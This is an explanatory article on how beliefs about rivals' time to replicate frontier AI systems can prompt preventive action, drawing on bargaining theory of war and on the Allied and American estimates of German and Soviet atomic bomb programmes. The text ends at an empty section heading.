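# Beliefs about rivals' ability to copy frontier AI systems, and the preemptive responses they provoke

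## What copying means, and why beliefs about it can lead to preventive action

When one country or company builds something its rivals cannot, such as an atomic bomb in 1945 or the most capable AI model of a given month, the rivals usually try to match it. Nobody knows in advance how long that will take, but governments and developers estimate it to help them decide whether to keep the work secret, sell a rival the machines it would need, race, or, in the extreme case, attack.

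A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A rival replicates a system when it reaches the same capability by any route, even without copying anything. Replication time is the time between a capability's first appearance and a particular rival matching it. This time is also called the follower's lag or the leader's lead. A well-funded laboratory in the same city and a state under sanctions on another continent will have very different replication times for the same model.

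### What a rival needs, and how it can get it

A developer makes a frontier system by training a model on a very large body of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips, and then training it further on particular tasks. A rival that starts from nothing needs compute (the computing power to train and run models), data, methods (the model's design and training recipe) and people skilled enough to make the recipe work. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a rival that obtains them can skip the training and needs only the much smaller amount of compute required to run a copy.

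Methods and people are separate items because some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and cannot pass it on through documents. An engineer who has rescued a failing training run knows things she never wrote down, and a rival with all her documents may still have to learn them by trial and error. This barrier varies between fields and can shrink. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, point out that synthetic biology explicitly aims to reduce the tacit knowledge needed to make new biological agents.

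A rival can replicate a system by four routes. One is theft of weights, code or confidential documents, by breaking into a network or with an insider's help. Stolen weights give the thief the finished system almost at once, while documents give only the methods, which are less useful the more the work relies on tacit skill.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. The follower asks the leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It doesn't need access to the leader's weights, and it can do all this through the same service that the leader sells to ordinary customers. The follower still needs compute and a decent model of its own to start from, and that model mostly picks up the behaviour that the questions drew out.

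Reverse engineering is working out how a finished product was built, for example by taking a machine apart. With an AI model, it means studying published papers, downloadable models and how the system behaves. The remaining route is for the rival to do its own research, but with the advantage of knowing that such a system can be built, which the leader did not know at the start.

Followers combine these routes in practice, so an estimate that considers only one will tend to be wrong. An analyst who assumes the rival is working alone will overestimate the replication time if the rival is stealing. Considering only theft may lead to an underestimate if the spies get documents but the hard part was know-how that nobody wrote down. The leader can also remove the delay by publishing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The replication time for that model is then close to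 zero for anyone with the computers to run it.

Estimates of replication often conflate three questions: whether a rival can copy the system at all, how soon it can do so, and whether it can then use the copy at scale. A rival may quickly demonstrate one working copy but be slow to run a million at once in its economy or army, because that requires chips, power and data centres. Measured lags between AI models, for instance, help in estimating how soon a rival can match a capability, but hardly help in estimating how widely it can use it.

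Some theory suggests that "how soon" matters most for conflict. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state sees only a noisy signal of a weaker state's progress towards new arms. In the model, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than whether the weaker state is arming. But leaders have worried about scale too. Levy notes in *Preventive War* that Japan in 1941 was troubled by its shortage of resources and its inability to keep up with American economic power, whereas Germany in 1914 feared the army that Russia would have in the field by 1917. According to Levy, researchers have barely explored which kinds of shift frighten leaders most.

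### Prevention, preemption and the commitment problem

Preventive action is action taken now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Preemptive action, in the strict sense, is striking first because an attack seems imminent. Levy separates them by motive: a side that preempts does not want war but thinks it has no choice, while a side that acts preventively wants to fight soon to avoid fighting later on worse terms. People mix up the two terms in everyday use. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses "pre-emptive war" where the strict term would be preventive. Levy also reserves "preventive war" for military force, and lists covert action, rearmament and alliances as other means to the same end. Preventive action in the wider sense also includes these milder means, among them suppression (secrecy, export controls, sanctions and sabotage).

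*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is the standard treatment of why a rational government would take preventive action when it could make a deal. Because war is destructive, for any outcome it might produce there should be some settlement that gives both sides as much as they expect from fighting, without the destruction. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from reaching such a settlement, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

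Fearon gives two good explanations for why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. One is that states have private information about their own strength and reasons to mislead others about it. Before the war of 1904, Japan had a much better idea than Russia of how well its army would fight. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. The same problem applies to replication time. A follower that is eight years behind would like to convince a nervous leader of this, but a follower that is one year behind and wants to be left alone would make the same claim, so the leader can't rely on it.

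The other answer is the commitment problem: a state that is about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. Fearon's model has two states, A and B, dividing something of value in each of many periods. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and will rise to p₂ tomorrow. B, still relatively strong, is deciding whether to fight now. The most that A can do to keep the peace is to give B everything in the first period. From the second period on, though, A will demand as much as its new strength allows, and both of them know it. B therefore prefers to fight today whenever

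δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one. Roughly, B attacks if the coming loss of power is large compared with what a war would cost it.

In this model, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is strong, not because it expects A to invade. The two states agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly, and neither is unusually greedy. Fearon's example is again 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break it. Fearon claims only that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by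 itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several cases that look different. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning whatever is left to divide after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. For preventive war between patient states the condition becomes very simple. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning will go up by Δ, the declining state fights when

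Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percentage points. An expected rise in a rival's chance of winning from 30 to 60 per cent would therefore provoke an attack, but a rise from 30 to 50 per cent would not.

Preemption fits the same pattern. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and if striking first brings a large advantage, that chance amounts to a sudden shift of power. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he does not find them arguing that one side would attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

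In a technological rivalry, the commitment problem can arise on either side, depending largely on how long replication is expected to take. If the leader thinks the follower will catch up soon, the leader is the declining party. It expects to lose its advantage, and the follower cannot credibly promise restraint once it is an equal. If the follower expects a long lag, the follower is the declining party, because it faces years in which the leader can exploit its position and cannot credibly promise not to. A follower that expects to catch up needs less reassurance, because the leader's restraint has to last only until then, as Patell and Guest (2026) observe of a possible American lead in AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

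These models assume that both states know how power will shift, but in practice states have to guess. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause war in this version, but less often, so the paper concludes that the older models predict too much war. That seems right for uncertainty about trends, but a rival's secret project may not show up in any trend.

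### Hidden investment

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts of power result from states' decisions to invest in weapons. The basic model of preventive war instead treats a state's rise as happening on its own, as when its economy grows faster than its neighbour's. The difference matters because other states can deter an investment.

If states can see each other's investments, a state will not start a programme large enough to upset the balance of power, because it knows its adversary would see the programme and attack. Peace therefore holds. If the programme can be hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret and reveal it when it is too late to stop. Its adversary understands this temptation and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

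*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of the same article, adds that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. One way to explain this is that if attacks reliably work, few states dare to start a programme, so most of the remaining suspects are innocent, but attacking is still tempting on thin evidence. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

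This gives commitment problems a smaller role and poor information a larger one. It also suggests that estimates of replication time should consider how visible each of the four routes is. Satellite pictures and purchase orders can reveal a rival building its own large computing centres, but the theft of a file may go undetected. Debs and Monteiro's logic implies that the hidden routes should cause more trouble than the visible ones, even when they are no faster, because the leader cannot rule them out and deterrence depends on observing what a rival does.

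The argument fits weapons programmes better than commercial technology. A state that gave up general computing or AI for fear of attack would lose more than one that gave up a bomb project, because it would lose a large part of its economic future. The threat of attack would therefore have to be much heavier to keep the peace when rivals can see the programme.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how a belief about replication time can become a reason to attack.

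The leader gains 10 a year from being ahead, and the follower loses 10 a year. Only the next 10 years count. Replication takes T years, so without an attack the lead lasts T years. An attacker gives up 20 to launch an attack, which works half the time.

A successful attack by the leader delays the copy by up to 5 years within the 10-year period, and the leader gains 10 for each year of delay. Since the attack works half the time, the leader's expected gain is 5 × min(5, 10 − T), which exceeds the attack's cost of 20 when T is below 6. A successful attack by the follower removes the whole lead and spares the follower a loss of 10 in each of T years. This attack also works half the time, so the follower's expected gain is 5T, which exceeds 20 when T is above 4.

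| Replication time T | Leader's expected gain | Follower's expected gain | For whom an attack costing 20 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 2 = 10 | The leader |
| 5 years | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 | Both |
| 8 years | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 8 = 40 | The follower |

If copying takes 2 years, the leader stands to lose its advantage for most of the period, and the follower only has to wait. If it takes 8 years, the leader is safe for nearly the whole period and gains little from further delay, while the follower faces eight years at a disadvantage. At 5 years, each side gains by attacking. Any gain for one side is a loss for the other, so if both attack, their combined payoff is 40 lower than if neither had.

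Suppose the leader believes T is 2 years when it is actually 8. It attacks, giving up 20 for an expected gain of 25. The true expected gain is 10, so the attack leaves it 10 worse off on average. The leader also misjudges the follower, which would have no reason to attack if T were 2. The leader may therefore see no need to guard against an attack, even though the follower has a strong reason to launch one if it knows T is 8.

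A leader that is uncertain, rather than wrong, can still attack when it should wait if it relies on its average estimate. Suppose it thinks that 2 years and 8 years are equally likely. The average is 5 years, at which an attack would be worthwhile. But the expected gain is the average of 25 and 10, or 17.5, which is too low to justify an attack. To justify one, the leader would have to be more than two-thirds sure of the short estimate, which is still well short of having conclusive evidence.

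The example leaves out a lot, above all retaliation. The leader's expected gain is never more than 25, so if the chance of retaliation adds 5 to the cost of an attack, the leader has no reason to attack at any replication time. The follower's gain can reach 50, so it can still have a reason to attack until retaliation adds 30. This difference should not be given much weight, because it follows from the assumption that a successful follower wipes out the whole lead while a successful leader gains at most five years. By contrast, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge war unlikely in either case, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) than to prevent one.

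The example also leaves out bargaining. At 8 years, the follower expects to gain 20 by attacking, and the leader expects to lose 40, so both would be better off if the leader paid the follower between 20 and 40 not to attack. But such a deal has the same commitment problem. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and attack the next year. If the leader pays in instalments, the follower has to trust a leader that may be growing stronger. Because the example has no deals, it shows when the follower does better by attacking than by doing nothing, which isn't enough to show when there would be a war.

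Levy's survey of the conditions for preventive war suggests further corrections to the arithmetic. A strike may not be worth the risk if the target can repair the damage within a few years, and the arithmetic assumes a delay of five years. It also matters how long a shift in power is expected to last. Britain in the mid-1930s thought that Germany's gains would be temporary, and Levy counts this as the critical reason for appeasement. The arithmetic also leaves out allies, domestic opinion and the damage that an attack does to international order, all of which affect real decisions.

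Finally, both sides can speed up their own development, which is also risky. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, where the more a state puts into safety, the worse it performs in the race. The winner uses the technology, and the less it put into safety, the more likely a disaster that harms everyone. When states learn how capable their rivals are, they compete less if they are far apart, which lowers the risk, but they cut safety drastically to win if they are close together. Overall, openness about capabilities lowers the risk in this model unless a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory.

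## The Allied fear of a German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one first. They were ahead, and the German project never grew beyond laboratory scale, but until late in the war they thought Germany might be level with them or even in the lead.

### Why the Allies expected a German bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons (uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei) and detected barium, an element roughly half as heavy as uranium. The uranium nucleus had split, a process called fission. If each fission also released new neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which could be controlled in a reactor or left uncontrolled in a bomb.

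Hahn and Strassmann published their result in January 1939, so everybody started from the same published work. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, above all Werner Heisenberg, and its army set up a fission research programme soon after the invasion of Poland that September. Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues (1995), in *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945*, think the Germans were probably ahead of the Allies for the next two years. The Allies' early fear was therefore not much of an overestimate.

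The Allies had very little direct intelligence on German nuclear work. Charles Frank, who worked in British scientific intelligence, recalled in an oral history held by the American Institute of Physics that his office kept only a "watching brief" on the subject and that sources had no general order to report on it. By May 1942 British agents had confirmed only that German research was continuing. Allied officials mostly reasoned from their own progress that if their scientists could see a way to a bomb, German scientists probably could too.

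They did have good information about heavy water, in which a rare, heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. It is an excellent moderator, meaning that it slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split uranium more readily. A ton of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of it, and before the war only Norsk Hydro's plant at Vemork in southern Norway, which had very cheap hydroelectric power, produced it in any quantity. Germany occupied Norway in 1940. Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had advised on building the plant, escaped to England in 1941, and contacts inside the company kept the British informed. The British learned that the Germans were increasing production, which made sense only if Germany was doing nuclear research. But they couldn't tell from this whether the Germans wanted a bomb or just a reactor.

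### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further results secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the participants' papers and interviews, reports that Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely, so he considered it cautious to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard considered it cautious to assume that a chain reaction would work.

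By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to have the journal delay the papers. Szilard and a colleague then cabled a proposal to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, their main competitor. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed to help, although Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

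The French refused Szilard's request to withhold their results. They believed in open science and expected a bomb to take many years, if it was possible at all. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A mistaken press report had persuaded them that an American group had already announced the key result. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. According to Weart, it prompted two separate letters from German scientists to their government. The paper thus helped to start the German project. Szilard's plan needed every capable laboratory to join, and AI developers face the same difficulty when they consider withholding a model.

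He had more success in 1940, when France and Britain were at war and already withholding their own results. He held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one showing that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This element, plutonium, turned out to offer the easiest route to a bomb. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process without noticing its connection with fission. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up voluntary censorship of American fission papers within weeks. But it was too late to hide the plutonium route. According to Walker's *Nazis and the Bomb*, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg, worked it out that summer with the help of foreign publications.

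### The graphite question

The secret that might have mattered most was the measurement of carbon's neutron absorption. Graphite, a form of carbon, can also serve as a moderator and is much easier to obtain than heavy water, but it works only if it absorbs very few neutrons. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague also asked him to.

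In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite from Siemens, the purest that German industry made in quantity. They measured 9.2 millibarns for the graphite and calculated 7.5 for carbon itself by subtracting what they took to be the effect of impurities. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable, and Germany relied on heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart therefore suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

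Walker, a historian of German science, rejects the idea that Bothe's mistake decided the Germans' choice of heavy water. In his account, they chose it because the Norwegian plant seemed able to supply enough for the first stage at relatively low cost.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth go further and argue that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. They recalculated his experiment with modern data and simulations and got a neutron absorption of about 7.7 millibarns for the Siemens graphite, compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon. The main cause was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that seven atoms per million were enough to spoil the graphite. Heating graphite does not remove boron, so makers had to start with coke (the solid left after heating oil or coal) that contained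 very little boron.

The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. In January 1941 Fermi, like Bothe, burned a sample and found less than half of the expected absorption in the ash. Szilard suspected that boron was escaping during the burning, but a physicist at their main supplier thought this unlikely. An unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and government powers to take over a manufacturer's production saved the American effort. Even Fermi's figure of 3.0 was partly luck. Park and colleagues think errors in the method made it so low, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

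A German army review of February 1942, which Park and colleagues translate, supports their explanation. The army knew by then that the Siemens graphite contained some boron and that the true figure for carbon was probably lower. It still ruled out graphite because it considered purer material practically impossible to make, and it did not mention cost. But the review also shows why heavy water looked attractive. Norwegian capacity had risen from 20 litres to a ton a year, and the Germans were preparing to expand it to four or five tons. Walker's explanation is therefore compatible with the one based on purity.

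If Fermi had published, the Germans would have learned that carbon was usable and that impurities were the problem. But Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, reported in April 1941 that boron might explain Bothe's result. Germany lacked suitable coke, and publication would not have provided it. However, a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have made purer graphite if anyone had asked. Park and colleagues suspect that he was thinking of treatment at higher temperatures, which would have left the boron in place. The secrecy therefore probably did little to hinder Germany, although a published figure might have prompted a more determined search for better material.

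There is also little evidence about how well the Allies kept the wider project secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), found almost nothing published on what German intelligence had learned about the American bomb programme. He warns against concluding from Germany's failure to build a bomb that it did not know about the programme, since the Germans may have received reports and not believed them.

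### The raids on Vemork

In April or May 1942 the British decided to stop heavy-water production at Vemork. Four operations followed.

| Date | Operation | Deaths | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1942 | Two gliders carrying 34 British soldiers crashed in bad weather, as did one of the aircraft towing them | 41 soldiers and airmen, some of whom the Germans killed after capture | None |
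| 28 February 1943 | Nine Norwegian soldiers entered the plant and blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water | None | Production stopped for five months |
| 16 November 1943 | 173 American bombers attacked the plant and the valley | 21 Norwegians | Little damage to the heavy-water equipment, but the Germans ended production |
| 20 February 1944 | Three Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry *Hydro*, which was carrying the remaining stock towards Germany | 14 Norwegians and 4 Germans | Most of the cargo was lost |

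The February 1943 raid on the heavy water plant at Vemork shows how much the Allies knew about the site. Joachim Rønneberg, who led the raid, had never seen the plant, but he could draw a map of its roads, buildings and guard posts from memory. His men crossed a gorge that the Germans had left unguarded and got in through a cable tunnel. They laid charges on the 18 cells in the cellar where the last stage of production took place, and left without firing a shot. But the British planners who sent them did not know what the heavy water was for.

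Njølstad and colleagues cite an estimate by Jomar Brun, who knew the plant's technical side, that Germany received 2.5 tons of heavy water from Vemork and might have received twice as much without the raids. The shortage, the project's low priority and the bombing of German cities probably all helped keep German physicists from achieving a chain reaction. But Germany had given up on building a bomb before the Allies launched their first raid on the plant, so the shortage was not what stopped it. Walker dates the turning point to the winter of 1941–42, when a quick victory became unlikely and the army first asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would need enormous resources and could not be ready soon. The army kept the work at laboratory scale. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he dropped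 the bomb project by the autumn of 1942, after physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years.

From the spring of 1943 the British increasingly believed that Germany did not expect a bomb in time for the war. The raids continued, partly because the Allies did not want to take any risks and partly because their own secrecy made it hard to reconsider. No one told Tronstad, who advised on the operations, that a heavy-water reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb. Physicists also did not brief the officers in charge on how many years Germany would need to collect enough heavy water, run a reactor and extract the plutonium. The planners were therefore trying to delay a German bomb without an estimate of when it might be ready.

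### What the Alsos mission found

In late 1943 the United States set up the Alsos mission to find out how far Germany had got towards an atomic bomb. Its soldiers, scientists and intelligence officers, later joined by British members, followed the advancing Allied armies. As late as November 1944, Allied analysts wrote that it was "extremely difficult to form a definite opinion" about the urgency and purpose of the German work. That same month the Allies took Strasbourg, where von Weizsäcker had been a professor. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read the papers he had left there and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. German physicists were still trying to start a chain reaction, which Fermi had achieved in December 1942.

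Later discoveries broadly confirmed this. The mission found an unfinished experimental reactor at Haigerloch in south-west Germany and collected about 400 secret reports. Walker notes, however, that in the last months of the war a small German group tested a device intended to produce some nuclear reactions. Nobody knows whether it did, and at best the device would have been far less destructive than the bombs dropped on Japan.

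The United States did not slow its own bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, left when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, but hardly anyone else did. A Soviet bomb became the next worry, and the Alsos mission increasingly worked to keep German material and scientists away from the Soviet Union and France. The British then held ten German scientists in a country house fitted with hidden microphones from July 1945 until January 1946.

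The greatest effect of German nuclear work was the fear it caused. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, argues that without the perceived threat the United States would not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) points out, however, that intelligence reports about Germany did not influence the American project's progress. Both can be true, because fear started the project, which then continued regardless of the reports.

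### Whether the overestimate justified the response

The case for acting is that underestimating Germany could have left Hitler as the only leader with an atomic bomb, which would have been far worse than the money and lives lost by overestimating it. Even a small chance of that outcome was worth a large effort to prevent. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the expected losses from starting a war hold states back, but the Allies and Germany were already at war, so a raid could not start one. A German reactor would also have been dangerous even without a bomb because, as Njølstad and colleagues note, Germany might have used it to make radioactive poisons.

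The argument against the Allied response is that, although the fear was reasonable at first, the Allies did too little to test it. Their own physicists were working through the same steps and could have estimated the minimum time Germany would need to build a plutonium bomb. By 1943 the British also had evidence that Germany was not making a serious attempt, and all 35 Norwegian deaths in the table came after that.

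The decision of 1942 looks right even though the belief behind it was wrong, because the Allies had no good way to check it and the possible loss was enormous. The bombing of November 1943 and the sinking of the ferry are harder to defend. The worst case can justify almost any raid unless planners keep reassessing how likely it is, and the planners of the later operations lacked the information to do so.

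## American estimates of the Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1950

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. American forecasters knew how to build a bomb and had only one serious rival to watch, two advantages they had lacked when they worried about Germany. Most still expected the Soviet Union to take longer than it did, and some of those who knew most about the American project made the largest errors.

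### The estimates

In 1944, Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the war, and his colleague James Conant estimated that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years (US Office of Scientific and Technical Information, Manhattan Project history). They also argued that a free country could not keep the secret for long (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). In April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Harry Truman that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would not hold it alone indefinitely (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

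General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three different estimates in three months of 1945 of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The historian Michael Gordin compares them with those of scientists and politicians in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates made by the CIA and its immediate predecessor.

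| Date | Who | Estimate | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Bush and Conant | Three or four years | The secret would not keep |
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | Three years for the science and five for the industry with a major effort, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace | Industry would be the main obstacle |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, to Congress | Perhaps six years | Soviet physicists were very able |
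| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret | Weak industry and poor engineers |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, Manhattan Project physicists | Five years | They weighed motives, talent, technology, starting point and uranium |
| October 1946 | The CIA's predecessor | Between 1950 and 1953 | Soviet capacity, projected forward using American experience |
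| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953 and almost certainly not before 1951 | Too little uranium and equipment |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | Too little uranium |
| July 1948 to August 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest | Too little uranium, and American, British and Canadian experience |

A few people expected a Soviet bomb too early. Bush and Conant's estimate meant 1947 or 1948 if they were counting from the day they wrote, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg guessed two years in December 1945 before changing his estimate to five. At the other extreme, Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build a bomb, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that it would not happen "for a long time to come".

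The CIA's estimates got worse over time. The range of 1950 to 1953 was reasonable for 1946, but later analysts put more and more weight on 1953. In July 1948 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter (1948), told Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that a bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 and most likely in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one a little over a year after that estimate. The agency had circulated the same dates again five days before the test.

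An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the explosion on a routine flight between Japan and Alaska, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, notes that the CIA's estimating office repeated the 1953 date three days before the announcement, apparently unaware of what the air force had found. Hillenkoetter later told Congress that the error was only a few months, which was true of the earliest date he had given but not of the one he had called most probable.

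### Why the estimates were too long

The CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union, so its analysts relied heavily on the American timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb.

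The dates suggest that American experience was a good guide to Soviet progress, though Steury thinks it was a poor one. The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later, almost exactly as long as the United States had taken. The analysts' earliest date for a Soviet bomb was five months late, mainly because they started counting six months late. Their main mistake was to treat this date as the worst case and to put the most probable date three and a half years later.

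American officials based their estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb mainly on its access to uranium. Groves and others thought uranium was rare, and an Anglo-American trust had bought up 97 per cent of the known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore for a large programme.

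American analysts also had evidence that the Soviet Union was producing uranium metal on a large scale. From late 1946, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported on the plant's output of very pure calcium, which soon reached 30 tons a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. So much calcium of that purity had no plausible use except to extract uranium metal from ore, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that this pointed to two large reactors, but they decided that a project of that size was impossible because the known ore could not supply it. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the CIA, later attributed this to hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, who were mostly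 scientists, trusted geological data more than reports from spies.

The Soviet Union was short of uranium in 1945, as the analysts believed. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Soviet leaders did not then know where they would get their uranium. A Soviet mission found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought saved him a year on his first reactor. In 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany. By 1951 about 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. The supply depended on how much effort went into searching for uranium, but the analysts had treated it as fixed.

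Better intelligence did not always improve the estimates. A joint American committee had firm proof by July 1949 that the Soviet Union was building up a large supply of heavy water. If Soviet reactors used only heavy water, they could not produce enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. But the reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb used graphite.

Groves thought Soviet industry would be the greater obstacle. In 1945 he consulted the companies that had built his plants, and Houghton describes their answers. A manager at DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, doubted that the Soviets would "live long enough" to copy such a plant, even with the plans. DuPont's president allowed at least four or five years. An executive at Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need ten years to build a gas diffusion plant, which separates the rare kind of uranium needed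 for a bomb, without American knowledge. In 1948 Groves told a popular magazine that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within a decade even if America had sent it every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered.

The industrialists were right that uranium enrichment would be hard, since the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. But a rival needs only one route to a bomb, and the plutonium route took about as long as DuPont's president had predicted. Groves, who had pursued both routes at once, seems to have based his estimate on the most difficult parts of the task.

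Groves also misjudged the resources Stalin would commit. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small laboratory project into the state's first priority. Gordin points out that the obstacles Groves named were the ones that slowed the Soviet project most. Stalin could overcome them because he could divert resources from civilian industry, use forced labour and strip factories from occupied countries. Groves's estimate of September 1945 had allowed for a major effort, but he left this out when he spoke to the Senate. Even after the Soviet test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) attributed the explosion to a top-priority programme that had presumably begun in 1943, although the crash programme began in August 1945.

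The estimates also did not account for Soviet spying. Gordin finds no sign that Groves considered it, although Groves knew more about it than any other forecaster. The CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from its agents in the Manhattan Project.

Institutional interests affected the forecasts too. The air force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the navy, which had reason to fear becoming obsolete, preferred a later date. In a summary of Gordin's book, Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) names the air force as the only institution that got the answer right. The air force's correct forecast is weak evidence that its analysis was better, since it had a motive to predict an early Soviet bomb.

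Gordin adds that many forecasters never specified what they were forecasting. "Five years" could refer to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1948. Their estimates seemed to corroborate each other, although they were often predicting different events. He thinks forecasts of AGI have the same weakness today.

### What espionage saved

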